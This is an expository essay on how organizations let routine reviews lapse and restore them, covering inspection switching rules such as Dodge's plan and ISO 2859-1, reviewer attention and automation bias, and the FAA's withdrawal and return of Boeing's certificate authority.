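# How organizations stop reviewing routine decisions, and whether they can start again

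## What it means to stop reviewing, and why checks lapse

Organizations check many routine decisions before they take effect. An inspector measures a part, a bank clerk compares a signature, or a programmer reads a change written by a colleague or a machine. Review here means that a person checks a single decision or output and has the power to change or stop it. Most organizations drop some of their reviews over time. Sometimes a manager removes the step, but often the step stays and people keep signing or clicking without looking. In both cases review has lapsed, meaning that real checking has ended, but only a manager who removed the step knows this.

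The signature on a card receipt is a familiar example of a check that lapsed. Shoppers signed so that a shop could tie the purchase to the card's owner. By the end, Fortune (2018) reported, they were scribbling a few lines on a keypad and retailers did not verify the result. NACS's *MasterCard Nixes Signature Mandate* (2017) relayed the view that hardly anyone at the checkout paid attention to the signature. Kirkpatrick's *No More Signing on the Dotted Line* (2017) reported that Mastercard already exempted more than 80% of its in-store transactions in North America, and announced that the requirement would end altogether in Canada and the US in April 2018. For the remaining purchases, the check lapsed in practice before Mastercard dropped the rule. When no one compares signatures, there is also no record of how many forgeries an attentive cashier would have stopped.

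### Four routes out of review

Review can end through a written rule, a decision based on evidence, a changed default or delegation, or habit. A single check can end in more than one of these ways, as the card signature did.

American banks offer the plainest example of a written rule for skipping review. In *Medford Irr. Dist. v. Western Bank*, the bank paid checks for less than $5,000 without anyone looking at the signatures. The law tolerates this. Under the standard an Ohio court quoted in *Rdh Enterprises v. Farmers Merchants* (2003), a bank that processes checks by automated means need not examine each one, as long as skipping the examination does not breach the bank's own procedures. Such a rule has a known boundary, and someone can be asked to defend it. But it also lets some unauthorized checks through. In *LOR-MAR/TOTO, INC. v. 1st CONSTITUTION BANK*, a bank with a $5,000 threshold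 for manual review honored five unauthorized checks in the summer of 2002. All five were below the threshold, and the largest was for $4,905.71. That may be chance, but a forger who can guess the threshold can stay below it.

To decide from evidence whether to drop a check, an organization runs a trial, compares results with and without the check, and removes it if results are no worse without it. The trial provides a baseline for judging later whether results have got worse. Some organizations also adopt a switching rule, which sets in advance which results will reduce checking and which will restore it.

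When an organization delegates a check or changes a default, somebody does make a decision, but it is about workload or convenience, and the loss of review is a side effect. For example, a regulator lets a manufacturer approve some of its own work, or a software team changes a setting so that an action goes ahead unless the user objects. The people who relied on the old check may never learn that it has moved.

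People can stop reviewing out of habit, without ever deciding to. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it. One examined the system's work at first, then eased off: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some knew they weren't checking, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others noticed only afterwards, including one who realized it when the AI cited an article that did not exist. Several kept prompting and approving but paid attention only to whether the final result seemed to work. This kind of rubber-stamping, or approving without examining, looks a lot like review from the outside.

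The interviews are few and rely on users' memories, so they cannot show how common this behavior is. They do show that the habit is partly reasonable, because these users checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short and when the tool had a good record.

### When a review pays

Dropping a review is often correct. Checking costs time, and most routine decisions are fine. Let p be the error rate, the share of decisions that are faulty. Let d be the detection rate, the share of faulty decisions put before a reviewer that the reviewer catches. Let L be the loss avoided by catching one fault, and c the cost of one review. On average, a review pays when

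p × d × L > c

Suppose one decision in 1,000 is faulty, each fault costs $5,000, and each review costs $2 in staff time. A reviewer who catches 80% of the faults prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $4.00 per review, twice the cost of the review. If the reviewer's attention slips and the detection rate falls to 30%, each review prevents only $1.50 in losses, less than it costs. Reviews break even at a detection rate of 40%.

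Over 100,000 decisions, 100 are faulty. An attentive reviewer catches 80 of them and saves $400,000 for $200,000 of time. An inattentive reviewer catches 30 and saves $150,000 for the same $200,000. A manager who looks at the inattentive reviewer's figures will want to cancel the review, and would be right to on those figures, because it loses $50,000. But the manager could improve the review instead, since an attentive one produces a net gain of $200,000.

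The manager cannot tell from the number of catches whether the reviewer has become inattentive or the process has improved, because the count measures only p × d, the fault rate times the share of faults the reviewer catches. An inattentive reviewer might catch 30 faults in 100,000 decisions when one decision in 1,000 is faulty, and an alert reviewer might catch the same number when the process has improved to about one fault in 2,700. The approval rate, the share of all decisions that the reviewer lets through, hardly helps, because it rises only from 99.92% to 99.97% if the reviewer rejects nothing by mistake. The manager can therefore mistake inattention for better quality and see dropping the review as a reward for good work.

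Once the review stops catching errors, the organization can estimate p only from the faults that surface later as complaints or losses. If the error rate then climbed to 1 in 200, an attentive review would be worth $20, but the organization would have no routine way of finding out.

One remedy is to place known faults, called seeded errors, among real cases and measure what share of them reviewers catch. That share is an estimate of the detection rate, d. Dividing the number of real faults caught by d gives an estimate of the total, so 30 catches at a detection rate of 0.3 imply 100 real faults.

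The rule is a simplification. A glance costs less than $2, so the rule can make a careless review look worthwhile. An average L can hide one very large loss among many small ones. Reviewing may also change p, because people may take more care when they expect a check, and forgers may go where nobody checks.

### Why reviewers miss faults in front of them

Scarcity of faults can cause much of a fall in detection from 0.8 to 0.3. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search displays somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, by Fleck and Mitroff, reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that a long run of correct "nothing here" answers leads people to give up each search sooner. People miss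 even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. The 27% is close to the 0.3 in the worked example at a similar rarity, although the 0.15% is the frequency of each kind of item, and the players met illegal items of some kind more often than that.

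Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing that it was a study and with cancer in half the cases, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The researchers acknowledge that the setting changed along with the rarity of cancer, but one would expect doctors to try harder when the patients seem real, so the setting probably doesn't explain the extra misses.

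Later work has qualified the effect. Fleck and Mitroff gave half of their 20 participants a key that reversed the previous answer. When targets appeared in 2% of displays, people without the key missed 31% and people with it missed 10%. Many of the misses were therefore hasty keystrokes by people who had seen the target, and an undo button is an easy fix for those. It probably helps radiologists less, since they spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Another experiment, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no rise in misses for rare targets even among novices, possibly because its task was easy. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) interrupted 60 online participants to ask whether they were thinking about the search. Mind wandering accounted for most of the effect in most of the analyses. However, the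 rare targets in that study appeared in 10% of displays, which is a high rate for routine review.

Telling people to slow down does little. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the display the searcher had not yet looked at. In the paper's own experiments, scattering seeded targets through the task worked better. People caught more of the real targets, but mainly those that resembled the seeds. Seeding can therefore raise the detection rate as well as measure it, though mainly for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

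Reviewers have another reason to stop checking when a machine made the decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Complacency, a related problem, is slack monitoring of a machine that has been working well. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Many reviewers work under these conditions, with their own jobs to do between approvals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people then overlook problems that the system failed to flag and act on advice that is wrong.

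People checking a machine's suggestions can accept many of the wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were responding to simulated AI advice under laboratory conditions.

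Other groups have behaved differently. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied rather little on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. An organization therefore has to measure its own detection rate rather than use one from another group's experiment.

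### What automation does to its supervisors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators must still take over when automation fails, but automation removes the practice they need to do it. Physical skills deteriorate over time without use, and people recall knowledge well only if they use it often. A formerly experienced operator may therefore be an inexperienced one when the automation fails, which is when the process is behaving oddly and calls for more skill than usual. The first supervisors of an automated plant have at least learned the job by hand, but their successors will not have had that experience.

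People's attention lapses before their skill declines. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also hard for a person to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes them better than people do. At most, the operator can say whether the decisions look acceptable.

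Bainbridge concluded that alarms are needed to detect rare events, but saw that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. One result is now called alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after many that needed no action. Researchers often track it through the override rate, the share of a computer's warnings that the user dismisses. A high rate doesn't necessarily indicate fatigue, because dismissing a useless warning is the right response. A similar problem occurs with AI agents, which take actions such as running commands or changing files. Many use a permission prompt to request the user's approval before an action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among users who approve prompt after prompt and stop paying attention to them.

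Bainbridge reasons mostly from process plants and flight decks and gives few measurements of lost skill. Later studies in medicine and aviation supplied such measurements. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, also in a position paper. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorize steps in a plan already under way. This shows that the new task is harder, but leaves open whether people will adapt to it.

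Bainbridge recommended practice, either through a short spell of hands-on control in each shift or on a simulator. Bainbridge thought artificial computer failures were a bad idea because operators would stop trusting the system. Airport screening partly addresses that worry. Becker and colleagues describe software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and immediately tells a screener who spots one that it was planted.

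### Four senses of "reversible"

Managers who drop a review often say they can always bring it back. They may mean any of four things, and if one is true, the others may not be.

- Authority is the power to order the check again. A bank that set a $5,000 threshold can lower it with a memo. An organization that delegated the check to another party may need that party's consent, or a fight.
- Capacity is the staff and time to do it. In the worked example, 100,000 reviews take $200,000 of somebody's time. If the organization used its savings to handle ten times as many decisions, the old team could now check a tenth of them.
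- Skill is the ability to do it well. Reviewers who return with a detection rate of 0.3 bring back the $1.50 review, which was not worth having. Where a machine has been doing the work, much depends on unaided skill, meaning how well a person does the task when the automation is absent.
- Repair is the ability to fix decisions already let through. It requires re-review, going back over past decisions that were approved without a real check, and it requires that the decisions can still be undone.

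A lapse by habit is unusual because the organization still has the authority to review decisions and still employs the staff to do it, but nobody knows that there is a review to restore.

There is usually also a deadline for repairing the damage from a lapsed review. Under the Oregon law at issue in *Medford Irr. Dist. v. Western Bank*, a customer who did not examine the bank statement with reasonable care and promptly report an unauthorized payment lost the right to contest it, unless the customer could show that the bank had failed to take ordinary care. The bank could resume reviewing signatures at any time, but that would not return the money to a customer who had reported too late.

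## Factory inspection: written rules for checking less and checking more again

Since the 1940s, factories have used exact rules for changing how much they inspect. In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published a plan for production lines that sets in advance when inspectors may check less and when they must check everything again. The plan has only three steps. According to ASQ, the American quality society, Dodge advised keeping a method simple if you want people to use it.

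### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

The plan has two settings, a whole number i and a fraction f. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the procedure, which amounts to this:

1. Inspect every unit until i units in a row are good.
2. From then on, inspect only a random fraction f of the units.
3. At the first defective unit in the sample, go back to step 1.

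Inspectors replace each defective unit they find with a good one. When the plan requires them to check more again, they do not go back to the units they skipped, so any defects in those units remain.

The amount of inspection depends on the line's defect rate, p. Write q = 1 − p for the share of good units. Full inspection lasts (1 − q^i) / (p × q^i) units on average, because the inspector has to wait for an unbroken run of i good ones. Sampling then lasts 1 / (f × p) units on average, until a defect turns up in the sample. Over many rounds, the average fraction inspected is

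F = f / (f + (1 − f)q^i)

If inspectors catch every defect in the units they check, only uninspected units can leave with a defect. The outgoing defect rate is then p × (1 − F), where p is the defect rate before inspection and F is the fraction of units inspected.

Take i = 100 and f = 1/20. On a line with 1% defects, full inspection lasts about 173 units and sampling about 2,000. The inspector looks at all of the 173 and at 100 of the 2,000, or 12.6% of the total. The same formulas give the other rows:

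| Defect rate of the line | Average fraction inspected | Outgoing defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 3% | 52.5% | 1.42% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.51% |

The outgoing rate peaks at about 1.5%, when the line makes about 2.5% defective units. A better line makes fewer defects, and a worse one triggers so much full inspection that most of its defects are caught. Dodge called this peak the average outgoing quality limit. It is useful because a buyer can calculate it from i and f alone, without knowing how good the line is. The formulas describe an endless production run, but Mayureesawan found in simulations that they are very good approximations for runs of 2,000 units or more.

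### When inspectors miss defects

The limit depends on inspectors recognizing every defect in the items they check, but people often missed rare targets in the experiments described earlier.

Suppose that inspectors on the 3% line detect only 30% of the defects in the units they check, like the inattentive reviewer in the earlier example. They then find defects in only 0.9% of those units. The switching rule depends on what inspectors find, so F has to be calculated from 0.9% rather than 3%. F falls from 52.5% to about 11.5%. On average, full inspection now ends after about 163 units instead of 668, and sampling runs for about 2,200 units instead of 667.

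The outgoing defect rate is p × (1 − d × F), where d is the detection rate. Here it is 0.03 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.115), or about 2.9%, so nearly all the defective units the line makes reach the customer. Most of the damage comes directly from the missed defects. If the same inspectors still checked 52.5% of units, about 2.5% of outgoing units would be defective. The rest comes from the rule, which sends inspectors back to full inspection only when they find a defect, so missing defects also leads them to check fewer units.

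When inspectors miss defects, the plan also can't guarantee its limit of 1.5% defective units going out. With perfect inspectors, a very bad line ends up under almost permanent full inspection and lets very few defects out. With a detection rate of 30%, even full inspection lets through 70% of the defects. If the line deteriorated to 10% defective, inspectors would check about half the units, and 8.4% of outgoing units would be faulty. Even with attentive inspectors who catch 80% of defects, about 2.1% of the units leaving the 3% line are defective.

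None of this would show in the factory's records, because a line with perfect inspectors and a real defect rate of 0.9% would produce the same run lengths and number of catches. The manager would again need seeded errors to tell the two cases apart.

### Rules for whole lots

Buyers usually receive goods in lots, or batches. An inspector takes a random sample from each lot and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. In 1955 Dodge extended to lots the idea that a good record earns less inspection. *Skip-Lot Sampling* (Perry, 1990) describes the method, in which inspectors skip some of a producer's lots after earlier ones have passed. Skipping lots saves more than taking smaller samples, but the skipped lots are not inspected. A version that Liebesman proposed as an American standard has three states: inspection of every lot, skipping, and an interruption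 of skipping, after which the producer may or may not regain the privilege.

The best-known switching rules for lots come from the US military, which needed a way to accept munitions during the Second World War without inspecting every one. The last version was the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), or MIL-STD-105E. It has three levels of inspection. Work starts at the normal level and moves as follows:

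| Move | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | All of these hold: the last ten lots (sometimes more) were on normal inspection and passed; the total number of defects in their samples is within a limit from a table; production is steady; reduced inspection seems desirable |
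| Reduced to normal | Any of these happens: a lot fails; a lot's sample falls between the acceptance and rejection numbers; production becomes irregular or delayed; other conditions warrant the change |
| Tightened to no acceptance | The number of failed lots in a run on tightened inspection reaches a set total |

Only a lot's first inspection counts toward the supplier's record, so a supplier cannot improve that record by resubmitting failed lots. If inspection is stopped, it resumes only after the supplier has corrected the problem, and then at the tightened level.

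The US Army stopped supporting the standard in 1995, but civilian versions remain in use. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the thresholds in the international version, published by the International Organization for Standardization. The rules for tightening inspection, and for returning from tightened to normal, are the same as in the military standard. Acceptance stops after five lots fail on tightened inspection, and reduced inspection ends after one lot fails.

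To qualify for reduced inspection under ISO 2859-1, a supplier needs a switching score of at least 30 and the agreement of the responsible authority. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, the score starts at zero. If the plan takes one sample per lot and allows two or more defects in it, a lot adds three points if it would also have passed at the next stricter quality limit. If such a plan allows at most one defect, each accepted lot adds two points. If the inspector can draw further samples before deciding, a lot adds three points if it passes early. Any lot that earns no points resets the score to zero, so a supplier needs 10 or 15 qualifying lots in a row.

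Both standards make it slow to relax and quick to restore. It takes ten or more good lots to get down to reduced inspection and one bad lot to lose it, just as Dodge's plan with i = 100 asks for 100 good units and reacts to one defect. An example from *Attribute Sampling Plans* helps to show what the asymmetry buys. For lots of 1,201 to 3,200 units and a quality limit of 1.5% defective, the ISO plans and the chance that a lot with 5% defects passes are:

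| Level | Sample | Most defects allowed | Chance that a 5% defective lot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 5 | 40% |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | 12% |
| Reduced | 50 | 3 | 76% |

A supplier with 5% defects has about one chance in 10,000 of getting ten lots in a row through normal inspection, so it will hardly ever qualify for reduced inspection. A single failed lot returns a supplier to normal inspection, but that failure can take a while to occur. If a good supplier on reduced inspection slips to 5% defects, three out of four of its lots still pass, and on average about four lots arrive before one fails.

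These figures again assume accurate inspectors. If inspectors catch 30% of defects, lots with 5% defects appear to have 1.5%, which is exactly the limit. These lots pass normal inspection 99% of the time and tightened inspection 88% of the time. Any ten in a row have about a 28% chance of scoring the 30 points needed for reduced inspection. The more elaborate rules fail in the same way as Dodge's because they also depend on what inspectors find.

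The rules are also meant to change the supplier's behavior. ISO said the 1999 edition was meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on suppliers, since a rejected lot costs them money. This pressure works only if the buyer applies the rules. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that buyers and suppliers who ignore the switching rules lose the protection the plans offer, and that buyers also miss out on smaller samples when quality is good.

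### The 2026 revision, and use on paperwork

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of ISO 2859-1, adds skip-lot inspection as a level below reduced inspection. The 1999 edition mentioned skip-lot sampling as an alternative but left the procedure to a separate document. The new edition lets a supplier on normal or reduced inspection move to skip-lot inspection and includes rules for moving back to normal. It also adds guidance on how producers and products qualify and how to choose at random which lots to skip. The choice should be random because people who know what won't be checked can take advantage of it, which is also why a bank's fixed threshold for checking signatures is risky.

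The new edition replaces the ready-made curves showing each plan's chance of accepting a lot with methods for calculating them. It also has a clause on inspection errors, which the 1999 contents list did not include. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, points out that "supplier" in the revised switching table includes internal suppliers, who release products from one process to the next. An organization can therefore apply the rules to its own departments.

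An organization can also apply these rules to paperwork. *MIL STD 105D*, the 1963 version of the military standard, listed data, records and administrative procedures among the things to inspect, and the scope of ISO's 2026 edition includes records and administrative procedures. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives billing records as an example, because errors in them delay payment and create extra work. In principle, a manager could use the same rules to decide how many of a clerk's or an AI agent's decisions to review.

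ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of lots, and users must apply it separately to each producer or process. An insurer following this rule could not pool two departments' claims decisions and relax review for both because the combined record looked good. The Department of Defense also warned that its plans do not suit work with defect rates of a few per million. At such rates, almost every sample is clean whether or not quality has fallen.

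### Errors that come in bursts

Dodge's 1.5% limit also assumes that the process is "in control," which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (1959) as every unit having the same chance of being defective, independent of the others. Real production often breaks both conditions, because a worn tool or a bad shipment of steel spoils many units in a row. *The Effect on AOQ in CSP-1 by a Type of Production Process* (1992) calls the assumption of independence unrealistic.

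Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a different one. As Hryniewicz gives it, the new limit is

(1/f − 1) / (1/f + i)

For i = 100 and f = 1/20 that is 19/120, or about 15.8%, more than ten times the original limit.

In the worst case, the line makes only good units during full inspection and only bad ones during sampling. Inspectors pass 100 good units and switch to sampling. On average they pick the 20th bad unit, so 19 bad units get out before full inspection returns. The cycle then repeats, with 19 defects in every 120 units, or 15.8%. Hryniewicz reports that White (1965) described this as the work of an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, and that critics consider a limit calculated this way hardly realistic.

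They have a point about machines, since a tool wears the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting. But a supplier who learns that inspection has relaxed can ship doubtful stock that week, so the higher limit deserves some weight with suppliers, even if none of them times it as perfectly as the demon.

Hillier (1964) considered a more moderate case, also described by Hryniewicz, in which a process runs at an acceptable level and then suddenly jumps to a worse one. For the example plan, Hillier's formula gives a maximum average of about 17 escaped defects beyond what the ordinary limit would allow. The harm from a single breakdown is therefore limited, provided that the inspector recognizes the first bad unit in the sample. With f = 1/20, an inspector who recognizes every sampled defect lets about 19 past for each one found, whatever the defect rate. If the inspector recognizes only 30%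 of sampled defects, the number rises to about 66.

Derman and colleagues also changed what happens when a sampled unit is defective. In one of their plans, inspectors check one unit chosen at random from each block of 1/f units, and if it is defective, they check the rest of its block before returning to full inspection. With blocks of 20 and a steady 3% defect rate, this recovers little, because the rest of the block contains on average only about 0.6 of the roughly 19 defects that have escaped since sampling began. It helps much more when defects occur in clusters, since the bad unit's neighbors are then likely to be bad too.

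### Finding the staff when full inspection returns

Dodge's rule works only if the factory has enough inspectors to return to full inspection. With f = 1/20, that return multiplies the work by 20 from one unit to the next. If a factory hired for the long-run average on a line where 1% of units are defective, it could inspect only 12.6% of units, about an eighth of what full inspection requires. It would then have to slow the line, hold units back or let some through unchecked. If it let units through unchecked, the 1.5% limit would no longer hold.

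Hryniewicz considers the return to full inspection after a single defect the plan's weakest point, because frequent changes in inspection intensity cause serious organizational problems. On the 3% line, sampling and full inspection each last about 667 units, so inspectors would constantly move on and off the job. Bell Laboratories was still working on the workload problem in 1958, when it published *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans*.

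Dodge and his colleague Torrey had proposed a gentler rule in 1951. Inspectors keep sampling after one defect and return to full inspection only if they find another within the next k sampled units, with k usually equal to i. For the 3% line, with k = 100, this cuts the average fraction inspected from 52.5% to 36% and raises the outgoing defect rate from 1.4% to 1.9%. The gentler rule reacts more slowly to a sudden deterioration, so Dodge and Torrey also offered a version in which inspectors check the four units immediately after the first defect and return to full inspection if any of them is bad.

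Other designs spread the change over several steps. In a plan that Lieberman and Solomon published in 1955, inspectors move from checking every unit to checking a fraction f, then f², and so on as good results accumulate. A defect sends them back one level. If f is 1/5, for example, they go from every unit to one in five and then one in 25. A defect at that last level multiplies their work by five, whereas going straight back to full inspection would multiply it by 25. However, this plan takes longer to return to full inspection when the line has become much worse, and in 1957 Derman and others proposed versions that drop back several levels or all the way.

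A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, allows the government to stop accepting a product if defects keep the supplier under full inspection for long periods. Acceptance can remain suspended until the supplier removes the cause of the defects. When sampling resumes, it starts at the tightened stage.

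## Aircraft certificates: the FAA takes back approvals from Boeing and returns them

The factory plans specify in advance which results bring back full inspection. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no such switching rule when it took the final approval of two airliner models away from Boeing, and it could not produce one when its officials first tried to give the work back. The FAA began taking back the approvals in 2019 and finished returning them in 2026. Before returning them in full, it shared them with Boeing for some months, which gave it a rare chance to compare the two sets of inspectors.

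### Who signs for a new airplane

Every new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate. It records a finding that the manufacturer built that airplane to the FAA-approved design, according to a letter Senator Maria Cantwell sent the agency (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Issuing it is the last stage of production. The FAA approves designs separately, so an airplane built exactly to a flawed design can still get its certificate.

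Boeing employees used to issue the certificates for most new Boeing airplanes on the FAA's behalf. They did so under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit inside a company carry out tasks for the regulator. The company must let the unit's members do this work without pressure from the rest of the business.

A review for the FAA (2023) traces this kind of delegation to individuals authorized between the 1920s and the 1940s. The Transportation Department's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, dates the first delegation to whole organizations to 1956 (DOT OIG, 2015). The main reason for delegating is that routine checks take up inspectors' time, and manufacturers have their own staff who can do them. FAA inspectors still issued a handful of certificates to stay in practice, including two to four a year for the 787 from 2017, according to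 Air Freight News.

### The approvals go back and forth

On November 26, 2019, the FAA told Boeing that the FAA itself would issue every certificate for the 737 MAX. The model had been grounded since March, after two crashes that killed 346 people, but *FAA Will Take Over Final Approval of Boeing 737 Max Jets* (Levin and Johnsson, 2019) reported that the FAA's stated reason was a backlog. Boeing had kept building the airplane and might have 386 in storage by the end of the year. Nobody had considered such a backlog when the FAA delegated the certificates. Signing each certificate itself would probably not have helped the FAA prevent the crashes, because the software implicated in them was part of the approved design.

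On February 15, 2022, the FAA also took back the approval of individual 787s. Boeing had found gaps at the joints between fuselage sections that exceeded its limit of 0.005 inches. By the end of 2021, 110 undelivered jets needed repairs, according to AviationPros' *When Boeing 787 Deliveries Resume, FAA Will Certify Each Plane Itself* (2022).

Both times, the FAA said what Boeing would have to do to get the work back. AIN (2019) reported that for the MAX, Boeing needed "fully functional quality control and verification processes" and stable deliveries, among other things. The conditions for the 787 were similar. These aims are reasonable, but two officials could look at the same factory and disagree about whether Boeing had met them.

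In August 2023, after more than 900 inspections, FAA officials asked their superiors to return both models' certificates to Boeing. The official who drafted the request cited steady improvement. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) checked this claim against the official's own data and found that the average number of issues per 737 inspection had risen by about 0.09 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, or nearly three in total. Only three inspections were available for the 787. FAA staff told the auditors that criteria for returning the certificates existed, but could not produce them.

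The rise may mean that the airplanes were getting worse, or that FAA inspectors, who had rarely done this job before, were getting better at it. Either way, the figures don't show steady improvement.

The request was still waiting for approval on January 5, 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. By the FAA's dates, the agency had already been issuing all MAX certificates for four years, although some press accounts, including Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), attribute Boeing's loss of signing authority to this accident. Boeing had delivered the airplane about two months earlier, so an FAA employee must have issued its certificate. Investigators published a photograph from Boeing's factory that shows the closed plug with bolts missing from three visible places. Interior panels would normally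 cover that area before anyone inspects the finished cabin.

After the accident, the FAA grounded 171 airplanes, stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production and put more inspectors in its Renton factory, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. It limited MAX production to 38 a month. The accident also seems to have ended the attempt to return the certificates, since Boeing got none of them back for another 20 months.

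### Alternating weeks as a test

From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA took weekly turns issuing certificates for "some" 737 MAX and 787 airplanes (FAA, 2025). Bloomberg's *Boeing Needs More to Claw Out of Restrictions, FAA Chief Says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, still thought Boeing needed to do more. In July the FAA (2026) announced that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whichever side issued the certificates. Boeing regained the authority to issue all of them on July 20.

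Alternating weeks provided a better test than comparing 2026 with 2023. The FAA and Boeing inspected the same models from the same factories over the same months, so a gradual change in production would have affected both sets of results about equally. FAA managers had also told the inspector general's auditors that nobody could tell whether Boeing had dealt with pressure on its inspectors until those inspectors were doing final inspections again. Alternating weeks let the FAA test this while still doing half the inspections itself.

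If the airplanes were equally good in the weeks when Boeing's unit inspected them and the weeks when the FAA did, comparable findings suggest that Boeing's unit caught about the same share of faults as the FAA's inspectors. That is some evidence against the worry that Boeing's people would approve airplanes without checking them properly.

It doesn't show that either side caught most of the faults. The FAA could have estimated the share each side caught by having both teams inspect some of the same airplanes separately. If each team found six faults on an airplane and only two were the same, each would have caught two of the six that the other found. That suggests that each team caught about a third of the faults and that the airplane had about 18 in total. If some faults were hidden from both teams, the true detection rate would be lower and the total higher.

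The airplanes' quality may also have differed between the FAA's weeks and Boeing's. Everyone knew whose week it was, and the factory could have prepared more carefully for the FAA's. If airplanes had ten faults each in FAA weeks and the FAA caught 60%, and they had 15 each in Boeing's weeks and Boeing's unit caught 40%, both would find six faults per airplane. But four faults per airplane would get through in FAA weeks and nine in Boeing's. There is no evidence that this happened. The FAA could have ruled it out by waiting until Boeing had presented each airplane for inspection and then drawing lots to decide who would inspect it.

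Boeing's unit may also have been more careful, and Boeing's managers less inclined to hurry it, because they knew the FAA would compare results. The trial therefore measured how the unit performs when the FAA does the work every other week, which isn't the arrangement that started on July 20.

The trial was also too small to reveal much about rare, serious faults. At about 42 airplanes a month, eight months of MAX production is about 340 airplanes, or 170 for each side. If one airplane in 1,000 left the line with a fault as serious as missing bolts, there would be about a 71% chance that none of the 340 had one. The certificate also comes at the end of production, so inspectors on both sides could miss the same faults if later work had covered them up. In a possible example on the 787, employees may have falsified records of required inspections where the wings join the body, according to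 FLYING's *FAA Launches Investigation Into Boeing 787 Production Line*. A colleague in the factory noticed the irregularity and reported it.

The FAA announced its conclusion without giving the number of airplanes or findings for either side, defining "comparable," or explaining whether the findings in Boeing's weeks came from Boeing's unit or from FAA staff checking its work. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) and *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) contain no figures from the comparison either. The alternation had lasted more than nine months by then, and the FAA did not say which eight months it counted. Outsiders can't check the result, which matters more than usual because the data did not support the previous claim of improvement.

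### What taking the work back required

The FAA had kept the authority to issue certificates, so it needed only a letter each time it took approvals back from Boeing or returned them. Its inspectors had also kept some of the skill by issuing a few certificates every year. This took little effort and meant the agency did not have to relearn the job from scratch.

The FAA's capacity is harder to judge. In 2019 the agency said it had enough inspectors to keep up with Boeing's expected deliveries. It later made Boeing schedule inspections in advance, which spread out the work and stopped the company from presenting airplanes without notice. The roughly 900 inspections up to August 2023 average about 28 a month.

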